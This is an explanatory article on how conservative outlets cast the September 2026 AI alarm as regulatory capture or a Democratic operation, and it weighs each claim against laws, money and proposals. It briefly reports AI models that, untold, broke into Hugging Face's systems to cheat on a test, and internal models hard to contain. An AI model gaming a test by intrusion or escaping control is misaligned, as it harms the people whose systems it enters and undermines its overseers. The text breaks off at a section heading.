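# The 2026 AI backlash in conservative media as regulatory capture and a Democratic operation

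## The AI alarm of September 2026 and the outlets that doubted it

In September 2026, with the US midterm elections less than two months away, fear of artificial intelligence became a national political issue. A researcher quit one of the leading AI companies and warned that the industry was gambling with human lives. The company's chief executive then called for slower development, and former President Barack Obama told Democrats to campaign on AI. In response, some conservative writers and broadcasters said that AI companies were stirring up the alarm to obtain rules that would protect them from competitors. Others said that the Democratic Party was behind it, seeking votes in November or power over speech after Donald Trump leaves office. Some on the right also blamed local protests against data centers on Democratic organizers or China.

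Frontier AI, the object of most of the fear, means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI and Anthropic. A data center is a building full of computers that train or run AI models, and it uses a lot of electricity and often a lot of water. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the firms it should govern, often by keeping out competitors. Fortune (2025) quotes the economist George Stigler's line that regulation is "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. An information operation is an organized and usually concealed effort to shape what a public believes. Conservative commentators shorten it to "op" or use the military slang "psyop". Concealment helps distinguish such an operation from the more ordinary case of a politician openly campaigning on a fear.

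### From July to mid-September

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during testing. Nobody had told the models to do it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the models had gone to "extreme lengths" to cheat on the test. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion a week earlier and suspected an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself. Hugging Face's chief executive saw no malice on OpenAI's part. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, made a similar announcement about its models that summer, and both companies paused some of their testing.

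The intrusion worried specialists and lawmakers, but a series of posts on X on Tuesday, September 8, reached the wider public. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic because the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also wrote that some people who build AI think it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what their makers intend), replied that Coxon was correct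 and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

Two days later, on September 10, Anthropic published a long report on people who had tried to misuse its Claude models. Vicens and Baptista (2026), in *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse*, reported for Reuters that the cases included attempts at biological weapons research and a suspected Russia-linked spying campaign against Ukraine, and that Anthropic also accused Chinese competitors of trying to extract Claude's capabilities. In one blocked request, a user sought help with a grant application for work that would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, noted that the report came soon after Coxon's resignation and that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that fall.

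Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) belongs to a series, with earlier reports in March, August and November 2025, and it covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. This makes its timing look less suspicious. The report is also less sensational than much of the coverage. The company cautions that the cases "aren't typical misuse", and only one of them involved its most capable models.

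On Saturday, September 12, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was now helping to build its own successors. And the Hugging Face intrusion had persuaded him that a more capable group of agents, equally out of line with its makers' wishes, could do catastrophic damage. His plan had three steps:

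1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuous access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

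Amodei expected suspicion, and wrote that Anthropic had argued for regulation for years, even when critics accused it of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the idea of a slowdown. By early December Amodei had published a sequel with principles for legislation, including compulsory risk assessments and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Mowshowitz (2026) goes through these principles one by one in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

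Obama spoke about AI on September 10, two days before the essay, at a fundraiser with House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries. 商傳媒's *歐巴馬敦促美民主黨領袖 將AI監管列首要任務* (2026), a Taiwanese digest of foreign reporting, gives that date. The public first heard of his remarks on Sunday, September 13, the day after the essay, when the New York Times reported them. Reuters' *Obama voices caution on AI, urges Democrats to tackle it, NYT says* (2026) relayed the Times account, in which Obama said AI could be "dangerous" without proper management. He wanted House Democrats to put AI oversight at the center of their agenda and, if they won the chamber, to open a public conversation on AI policy. He also wanted the 2028 presidential candidates to take up the subject. Jeffries agreed that legislation was urgent.

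The Associated Press' *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026) quotes a transcript that Obama's office released. In it, Obama advised candidates to tell voters "Here's our plan for safety" and to think concretely about lost jobs. On the same Sunday, Trump, at his golf resort in Ireland, blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces."

Data centers had been an election issue for longer, and for different reasons. The Associated Press reported that people in both parties worried about farmland, water supplies and electricity bills, and that candidates of both parties were keeping their distance from the projects. By mid-September the two subjects had begun to merge. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) describes a September 12 meeting with a Democratic congresswoman in suburban New Jersey, where neighbors asked about data centers and about self-improving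 machines taking over the world.

### The outlets

The Federalist is an online magazine about politics, culture and religion that Ben Domenech and Sean Davis launched in 2013. Its editor in chief, Mollie Hemingway, is also a Fox News contributor. She criticized Trump during the 2016 primaries and later became a firm supporter.

The conservative news and commentary sites HotAir and Townhall both belong to Townhall Media, part of the Salem Media Group, a conservative broadcasting and publishing company. Salem also owns the blog RedState, and in 2019 it bought PJ Media, where writers called the opposition to data centers a Democratic campaign. Agreement among these sites therefore counts for less than agreement among separately owned ones would, although common ownership alone doesn't show that anyone told the writers what to say.

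Legal Insurrection is a conservative blog on law and politics founded by the law professor William Jacobson. The New York Post, a daily tabloid, reaches far more readers than any of the blogs. It belongs to News Corp, which the Murdoch family controls along with Fox.

### What they published

The main pieces on the alarm came out within a week:

- September 11, HotAir. Strom (2026), in *What's Behind the Current Anti-AI Propaganda Campaign?*, asked why Coxon's warning drew so much attention when AI executives had been saying the same things for years.
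- September 13, *Fox News Sunday*. Hemingway called the alarm a "massive op" and said that the companies at the top wanted regulation to keep others out.
- September 14, HotAir. Strom (2026), in *The 'Anti-AI' Panic Is Led by...AI Companies*, argued that the companies were pushing panic to get regulation, limit competition and secure bailouts.
- September 14, Washington Examiner. Gurdon (2026), in *Lies, damned lies, and the AI scare*, compared the alarm to past policy panics, but allowed that real dangers call for caution.
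- September 14, Fox News. Hewitt (2026), in *Spare us the AI apocalypse rhetoric. Let Congress decide what comes next*, wanted Congress to lead on AI rules, and not the chief executives.
- September 15, HotAir. Strom (2026), in *The 'AI Regulator' The Companies Are Agitating for Is...the AI Companies*, claimed that AI companies were paying for the campaign to regulate them, for political gain.
- September 15, Legal Insurrection. LaChance (2026), in *Mollie Hemingway*, presented her remark as an explanation of the "hysteria" and accused Democrats of inciting panic.
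- September 16, Fox News Radio. Brian Kilmeade's program asked whether the proposed guardrails, meaning legal or technical limits on AI, were real safety measures or a Democratic push before the midterms, in the summary by Caterina (2026), in *AI Hysteria Causing A National Overreaction*.
- September 16, *The Untold Story*, a Fox podcast. The announcement by Mikan (2026), in *AI 'Doomerism', Big Tech Regulation, & The Battle For The Senate*, described a "sudden, coordinated push" for regulation. The guest was Matt Whitlock of the communications firm CRC Advisors.

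Three of these nine items are by one writer at HotAir, and four come from Fox programs or its website. Legal Insurrection's article mostly reports one of the Fox appearances. So fewer people reached the suspicion independently than the number of headlines suggests.

The skeptics don't all suspect the same thing. Hewitt objects to executives setting the terms of a debate that belongs to Congress, and someone with that objection could also want strict rules. Gurdon worries about empowering regulators or entrenched corporations. Kilmeade's program phrased its accusation as a question.

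Strom's articles show how the argument changed during the week. Coxon's sudden fame prompted his first piece, which appeared before Amodei's essay and before the New York Times reported Obama's advice. Strom found it odd that a man with almost no followers went viral within minutes and that the Wall Street Journal had the story before the posts went up. He did not call the warning false, and said he did not know whether AI threatens human existence. HotAir's topic tags for that article included China, data centers and AI regulation, but no political party. The tags on his third piece, published four days later, included Barack Obama, the "Democrat Party", censorship and the 2026 elections.

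On November 10, a week after the midterms, Whitley (2026) was still arguing in Townhall's *Panic-Induced AI Regulations Are Backfiring* that panic was driving AI rules, to the benefit of America's competitors.

Distrust of the executives also extended beyond the right. Barrett, writing in Tech Policy Press, called their apocalyptic talk a "misdirection play". He argued that if Amodei believed companies must slow down, he could slow down his own, and Hemingway made much the same point on television. But Hemingway thought the executives were asking for regulation because they wanted it, while Barrett thought their grand appeals for national and global rules helped them put it off. Barrett proposed that Congress start legislating.

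### How a television remark traveled

Hemingway's appearance on *Fox News Sunday* did more than any single article to link these suspicions. The host, Shannon Bream, asked her about Amodei's worry that China might cheat on an agreement to slow down. Hemingway replied with the regulatory capture argument and added that the "six or seven top AI oligarchs" were aligned with the Democrats and wanted to keep control after Trump. She also said that concern about AI was legitimate and that she shared it.

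RealClearPolitics, a political news site, published a transcript. On September 14 The Federalist, her own magazine, posted the clip on X under a caption about "Democrat-aligned AI oligarchs". The post quoted her words about legitimate concern but left out her statement that she felt that concern herself. LaChance's article followed on September 15, and on September 17 a user of Free Republic, a conservative forum, posted its full text, including the transcript.

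LaChance's article changed Hemingway's claim. She had accused company heads who lean Democratic, whereas he opened with Democratic politicians "inciting panic". He also used the word "hysteria", which Hemingway does not use in the transcript. He mentioned that Trump was already questioning China's role, and ended by presenting Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer's request for a classified briefing as a further red flag. The short article casts suspicion on Democratic politicians, China and the companies, but its only evidence against the companies is Hemingway's reading of their motives.

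### The claims to be tested

Taken apart, the framing contains several claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

- AI companies seek protection from rivals. The test is what rules they ask for, whom those rules would burden, and how the companies spend their political money. The claim could hold even if every executive sincerely fears the technology.
- Democrats seek control of speech. This depends on what their bills would let officials do to the output of AI models. A law can favor large companies and leave speech alone.
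- Democrats coordinated the alarm. Here the evidence would have to concern planning before or during the week of September 8. A party that takes up a fear after it has spread is being opportunistic, which is a lesser charge.
- Democrats or China manufactured the opposition to data centers. These are really two claims. Party money and organizers would support the charge against Democrats, and foreign accounts or funding the charge against China. In either case there is a further question of whether residents would have objected anyway.

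Any of these claims can be true while the others are false, and some of them conflict. The companies that supposedly profit from the panic need data centers to build their models, so they have little reason to welcome a movement that blocks construction. None of the claims, if proved, would show that frontier AI is safe. Strom left that question open, and Hemingway told Bream that she was worried herself.

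## The claim that AI companies want regulation to shut out rivals

When Shannon Bream asked about China on *Fox News Sunday*, Hemingway began by talking about Amodei. She said he runs an AI company and "if he really believes these things, he has complete control," according to the RealClearPolitics transcript that LaChance quotes. Bream added that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, was saying the same: "Just do it, you run the company, do it."

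Hemingway then described regulatory capture as a familiar Washington habit, in which companies that have reached "the top of the heap" want regulation that stops smaller competitors from rising. She brought up the executives' ties to the Democrats only after that, and used the phrase "massive op" in her last sentence.

Her two arguments are independent, because the capture argument is about what a company gains from rules and the remark about complete control is about whether Amodei means what he says.

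### Sacks's charge and Anthropic's reply

The capture argument was more than a year and a half old by then. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that AI companies asking for regulation might simply be trying to crush future competitors.

On October 14, 2025, Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House "AI czar", accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, who had described AI on X as a "real and mysterious creature", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025) reports that Sacks also held Anthropic "principally responsible" for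 a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging startups.

The quarrel was probably about California's SB 53, an AI transparency law that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two weeks earlier. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, and OpenAI said only after the bill passed that it could "live with it".

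Clark called the attack "perplexing". A week later his chief executive gave a fuller answer in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). Amodei wrote that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He said that Anthropic preferred one federal standard to many state laws, but that Congress was too slow to wait for. He added that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them are Anthropic's customers.

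The exemption is a good answer to this claim. The point about customers is weaker, because those startups mostly build products on models like Claude. A company that wanted to keep out rivals would worry about the few startups that train their own large models, and it could still treat the rest well.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also made this accusation. In a November 2025 post, he told a senator that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture" (Fortune, 2025). LeCun thought the aim was to restrict open-source models. That month, the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) argued that Anthropic was asking for regulation that it could afford and others could not.

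Sacks and Amodei argued about it again in August 2026, a month before the alarm. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks predicted long queues of models waiting for approval, as at a motor vehicle office, and a handicap against China. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to write proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" and favor smaller ones. He also said, correctly, that whether regulation leads to capture depends on its content, which means the claim can be checked.

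### How a rule can protect the companies it binds

The economist George Stigler set out the theory in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He treated regulation as something that industries demand and politicians supply in return for votes and money. A government can help an industry in ways that companies cannot manage themselves, by paying subsidies, keeping out new firms, holding back substitute products and fixing prices. Each of the few companies that benefit gains enough to make lobbying worthwhile, while the cost is spread over millions of customers, hardly any of whom lose enough to organize.

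One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new trunk airline start since 1938. The radio host Erick Erickson used the same example in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, September 2026), the fullest conservative statement of the case against the AI companies.

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by Bruce Yandle, an economist then at the Federal Trade Commission, explains how such rules win public support. Baptists in the American South publicly argued for a ban on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons. Bootleggers wanted the same ban because it gave them Sunday's customers. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, applied the comparison to AI in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), with safety campaigners as the Baptists and chief executives as the bootleggers. Yandle's Baptists were sincere, however, and the bootleggers' profits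 had no bearing on whether liquor did harm.

When a safety rule favors large companies, it usually does so through fixed costs. Auditing a model takes about as many lawyers and engineers for a developer with a hundred customers as for one with a million. Townhall's *Why the Bernie-AOC AI Strategy Is a Gift to Big Tech* contrasts a three-person startup with incumbents that have "thousand-person legal budgets". The table below uses invented numbers for a rule that costs every covered company $10 million a year, first without an exemption and then with one for companies under $500 million in revenue.

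| Invented company | Yearly revenue | Cost as share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as share of revenue, with exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giant | $20 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Challenger | $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Startup | $20 million | 50% | 0% |

Without the exemption, the rule would probably put the startup out of business but barely affect the giant. The exemption spares the startup from paying anything, which gives it a small advantage over the giant. But the challenger, the company the giant has most reason to fear, still pays more than thirty times the giant's share. A size threshold therefore resolves the complaint about three-person startups, but only partly resolves it for a company large enough to compete at the frontier.

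Erickson's remedy is liability, meaning that a company pays for the harm its products do. He argues that liability grows with what a product does, so it would cost Anthropic more than a newcomer, and he notes that Amodei doesn't mention it in his September essay. Strom also prefers liability to government rules. But liability can also favor large companies, because they can survive lawsuits that would bankrupt a startup. And once bankrupt, a startup cannot compensate anyone for a catastrophe.

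### Whom the laws cover

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which only very expensive training runs reach. Only those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Smaller developers of such models must still publish a shorter report about each model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Amodei therefore slightly overstated the exemption, but nearly all startups fall outside the law.

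New York's RAISE Act also has a $500 million revenue threshold, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The Decoder reports that Anthropic backed this law too, along with a transparency bill in Illinois. Anthropic's own revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to a Bloomberg figure that Kahn cites. A rival's revenue could therefore reach about 0.8 percent of Anthropic's before the main duties of either law applied to it.

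Lawfare adds that startups say these carve-outs don't spare them. That could be reasonable, since a growing company may have to prepare for the rules before it reaches the threshold, or follow them because a large customer insists. Still, laws that require companies to publish their safety plans and report incidents are a poor way to shut anyone out of a market.

Anthropic's more recent proposals go further. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called for an agency modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Outside testers would check models above a computing-power threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could bring on the other three sooner. The government could block models that failed. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'*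 (2026) notes that he wanted to limit this power to those four dangers and include safeguards against political favoritism.

The capture argument is stronger against this plan because a computing threshold can catch a new company that has raised billions to train a large model but has sold almost nothing. Such a company would have to pay for testing before it had any revenue, and it would also lose time if the testers were slow. Sacks's queue could form under this plan, but not under SB 53, which requires no approval.

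Congress had three major proposals before it by early December 2026, none of them law. The AI policy publication Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three are aimed at frontier models, and each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in ways that matter to the capture claim:

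- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form. A commentary on the bill in Fortune (2026) expected it to create a profession of independent verifiers outside the AI companies, and eventually an insurance market that relied on their findings.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company released an advanced model. It comes closest to what Sacks and Erickson fear.
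- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models act in unintended ways against third parties, which is much of what Erickson and Strom asked for.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, so they would do little for companies that wanted federal regulation mainly to escape the laws in California and New York.

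### Open models and Meta

Regulation can also burden competitors in ways other than fixed costs. Some developers release "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, and which the developer can't recall once people have copied them. A rule that lets an agency pull a dangerous model off the market therefore suits a company like Anthropic, which controls access to its models, much better than it suits an open developer. This is an example of holding back substitutes, which is on Stigler's list.

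Erickson thinks Meta has the most to lose here, and estimates that its open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls* (Hallas, October 2026) reported that critics saw the safety push as a way to sideline American companies that favor more open models. Meta is too large to benefit from an exemption for startups, so a law with one could still entrench two other large companies against it.

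Anthropic had already had to defend itself on this point. On July 24, 2026, 25 companies published a letter urging policymakers to support open-weight models, and Anthropic did not sign it, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic*. Amodei answered that his company had "never advocated for a ban", but he did want mandatory safety testing for "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed", as Capital Brief quotes him. Open models could still fail such tests more often, because testers may assume that users will remove the safeguards. That would help Anthropic, but it might also be the correct result, because users do remove safeguards. Since Anthropic's commercial interest and the safety argument support the same policy, a critic can't settle the matter just by showing that Anthropic would benefit.

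### Would the companies pay for their own regulator?

Strom claimed that AI companies were funding an outside nongovernmental organization and proposing it as the industry's de facto regulator. The organization most often named was METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, including whether they have dangerous abilities. Amodei had said that third-party evaluators such as METR should get desks and access badges at Anthropic. Altman committed OpenAI to the same arrangement within a day.

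METR says it takes no funding from frontier AI companies, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) in Axios. So Strom's headline is wrong about METR if it refers to direct payment. Personal ties give his suspicion more support. Curi found that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face intrusion is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and that an Anthropic employee had just moved to METR. A spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Sacks more broadly accused METR of being "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". People in AI safety reply that the field is small and that former employees of the companies know best how to test the models. They are probably right, but relying on industry insiders for these reasons is also how capture usually begins.

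METR would not be a regulator under Amodei's September plan either, because it could only inspect and report. Under his June plan, a government agency would decide whether to block a model. Eight days before the June plan, OpenAI had published a different scheme in which, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the evaluator cannot block a release.

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an AI standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that polices American stockbrokers and is funded by them. He wrote that the funding "would need to be substantial and likely mostly come from industry". Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down* quotes and attacks this passage. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains that the body's reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition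 for selling a model.

The Trump administration was itself considering the proposal closest to the self-funded regulator that Strom attributed to AI companies and Democrats. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the proposal, for a FINRA-style AI regulator under the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing it that summer, according to Lawfare. On September 3, less than two weeks before Strom's article, the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argued that it might be the best option available.

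A FINRA-like regulator for AI could shut out competitors if membership were compulsory and its rules suited the largest members. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, quotes a supporter who lists mandatory membership and industry funding among its key features. Morgan objects that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. Most critics worried instead that the regulator would be too lenient with the companies funding it. Fortune (2026) quotes an analyst at the research firm Gartner as saying that "self-regulation is not viable". The Council on Foreign Relations offers a partial remedy, in which AI companies could pay for the shared testing equipment but only money from outside the industry should pay for deciding what counts as safe.

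### Election money on both sides

Most of the leading AI companies' early political money went to opposing regulation, which is evidence against the claim that they wanted it as a group. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers who included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports a single federal framework that would override state AI laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

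Anthropic took the other side in February 2026, when it announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards such as published safety plans and prompt incident reports. The gift was about a fifth of Leading the Future's initial funding.

The companies also lobbied directly. In May, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) described how industry leaders talked the president out of a measure that much of his own movement would have liked. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) reported that founders and venture capitalists at San Francisco's Tech Week were delighted when Trump later called for self-policing. Sacks could fairly cite their reaction as evidence that small companies expect regulation to hurt them. But Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman are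 not small, and they were paying to prevent the kind of state rules that incumbents supposedly want.

Researchers who study capture in AI policy also tend to worry more about weak rules than about rules that shut out rivals. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, who mainly feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that emphasized some goals at the expense of others. The last of these could fit Hemingway's version of the claim.

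*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looked for patterns of industry interference and found many cases. According to The Register's *Big AI is subverting regulations just like tobacco and oil firms*, one of the most common patterns was "narrative capture", in which companies steer public discussion to suit themselves. A conservative who thinks Amodei is scaring the public for profit might recognize that description, but The Register's example is that the European Commission adopted the industry's call to "simplify" the EU's AI Act before it had fully taken effect.

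Writing from the right, Carney (2026) argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that "capture" is the wrong word because big business created these regulations and never had to take them over. That fairly describes SB 53's revenue exemption, which Anthropic helped to write, but the point is less damaging because the exemption didn't favor Anthropic.

### "He has complete control"

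Hemingway also argued that Amodei could simply stop. A White House official similarly told Curi that companies that find the situation so dire have "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models."

The usual reply is that one company's pause achieves little if its competitors continue. According to Lawfare, a company that spends more on safety releases its models later, loses customers, and may then lose the investors who pay for its next generation of computers. The table shows this with invented scores, where higher is better. Each cell gives the company's score first and its rival's second.

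| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Company pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Company continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The company does better by continuing whether its rival pauses (4 against 3) or continues (1 against 0). The rival reasons in the same way, so both continue and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both paused. They will both pause only if they have an agreement that each trusts the other to keep. On this view, a company is not hypocritical if it asks for a rule that binds everyone but declines to follow it alone.

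*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that American antitrust law might forbid rivals to coordinate a halt. Because of that risk, Amodei wanted the government to mediate the talks, or at least permit them. Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that the law had to give way "so you can form a cartel". He has a point, because a price-fixing cartel has the same table of scores. Each member gains if all hold back, each is tempted to cheat, and all would like the government to enforce the deal. The scores don't show whether the restraint benefits the public, as safer technology would, or harms it, as higher prices would.

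The reply also doesn't fully answer Hemingway's question. It assumes that a company that pauses alone gives up its position without making anyone safer. But suppose that a disaster would outweigh any profit, and that it is twice as likely when two companies race as when only one does. If both companies get −10 when both race and −5 when only one does, each does better by pausing even if its rival continues. So an executive who builds a model that he says might do catastrophic damage has to believe that stopping would hardly reduce the danger, or that his company's presence at the frontier makes the others behave better. Amodei may well believe one of these, but outsiders can't easily test either.

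A company also has options between racing and quitting. OpenAI paused parts of its AI training for two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August, Kahn reported. Anthropic opened itself to outside evaluators on its own initiative. Neither company lost its lead as a result, which suggests that the companies have more room to act alone than the table implies. Barrett, who is not on the right, likewise argues that the major companies could immediately impose stricter testing on themselves to keep experimental models out of other people's servers.

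### Why ask for rules that hurt?

Trump asked why an industry would request rules that would ruin it, and his question weakens the capture claim. Capture theory can explain such a request only if the rules would hurt rivals more than they would hurt the companies asking for them. SB 53 has little effect on small rivals, and a real limit on the pace of frontier AI would hurt the leaders most, because their revenue and valuations depend on the next model. Amodei's plans might still benefit Anthropic if Congress weakened the burdensome parts and kept the rest, or if the leaders could halt the race while they were ahead.

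Another possible explanation is that the companies already faced government interference and wanted it to be predictable. The administration had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and Trump had called its people "leftwing nut jobs", as Fortune (2026) recounts. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls and forced the company to disable it temporarily. Lawfare reports that neither the developers nor, apparently, the government thought this improvised approach was working. Anthropic's treatment looks very unlike that of a company that has captured its regulator, and a company in its position has reason to want written rules and an appeal process even if it isn't trying to shut out competitors.

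Matt Stoller, an antimonopoly writer, suggested that AI companies had another motive, which was to attract money from investors. He first published this argument on September 11, two days before Hemingway's appearance. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026), he wrote that AI executives had "engineered a slow-motion panic" while Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, and that the companies were probably unprofitable and faced cheap Chinese open-source models. He thinks the greater danger is letting the people who build AI decide how the public governs them. Barrett mentions a related theory, "doom marketing", that executives exaggerate what their products can do, for evil as well as good, to impress investors and customers.

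Stoller and Hemingway distrust the same people for some of the same reasons, but Stoller concludes that government should take the rule-writing away from them. Erickson's column in The Alpena News raises a separate problem for the investment motive. Citing CNBC, it says that Anthropic's share filing would list the backlash against AI as a business risk. A panic that impresses some investors may frighten others, and it certainly encourages regulators to act.

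Axios reported on November 24, 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some thought training should stop. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff would presumably be calmer in private if their executives were only performing. The report therefore makes it difficult to treat the alarm as just a sales pitch or lobbying tactic, though sincere employees can work for a company that also benefits from their fears.

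The staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Withholding its best model from customers wouldn't necessarily reduce a developer's advantage over its rivals either, because it could still use the model to build the next one, which competitors without such a model could not do.

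## The claim that regulation would bring censorship and Democratic control

Hemingway thought the executives wanted more than a market without competitors. She told Bream that they also meant to keep up "censorship and control" after Trump leaves office. Her prediction rests on three premises:

1. The people who run the top AI companies side with the Democrats.
2. AI will strongly influence what people read and what they are able to say.
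3. A regulator created now would outlast Trump and serve whoever governs next.

The second premise is the easiest to accept, because each company already decides what its models will decline to discuss. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini model from making pictures of people after it had drawn racially diverse German soldiers of the Nazi era. No regulator had asked Google for those pictures. Executives who want to slant their models can already do it without a new law. Regulation would add to the danger only if it kept companies with different politics out of the market, or if it gave officials a way to pressure all the companies at once.

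Other writers were blunter than Hemingway. In *The Democrats Push AI Panic Ahead of the Midterms*, Stone (2026) feared "thought policing and surveillance" if Democrats gained control of AI, though she also wanted safeguards. With the headline *A Few Stray 'Terminators' Are Worth Blocking Leftists*, Sellers (2026) accepted some rogue machines in exchange for preventing an "AI information monopoly".

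### The quarrel over social media

As evidence, Stone said that under Biden the Democrats "used the FBI to police speech on Facebook and Twitter". Many conservatives remember it this way, and part of that account is accurate.

In August 2026, Type Investigations, a nonprofit newsroom, traced the history of conservative complaints about censorship with MIT Technology Review. After Russia's influence campaign in the 2016 election, social media companies began removing more false and foreign material, and some conservatives lost their accounts. During the pandemic, the companies took down posts about Covid-19, including claims about where the virus came from, and parts of the federal government sometimes encouraged them. After the January 6 riot, they banned Trump. Dannagal Young, a political communication scholar, told the reporters that conservatives came to feel "Not everyone's getting censored,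 just us."

In April 2022 the Biden administration announced a Disinformation Governance Board inside the Department of Homeland Security, but gave few details of what it would do. Its director, Nina Jankowicz, resigned three weeks later after threats and abuse, and the board never met. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, added to complaints of government censorship in August 2024, when he wrote to Congress that Biden officials had repeatedly pressed his company to remove Covid-19 content, including humor, and that he regretted not resisting more openly.

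In December 2023 the Daily Wire, the state of Texas and Hemingway's own magazine, The Federalist, sued the State Department, accusing it of funding organizations that steered advertisers away from conservative sites.

Some of the contacts that conservatives object to took place while Trump was president, including FBI meetings with social media companies before the 2020 election. This weakens the claim that such contacts are a Democratic practice, but it does little to reassure anyone who fears that career officials will influence speech whoever is president.

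### What *Murthy v. Missouri* decided

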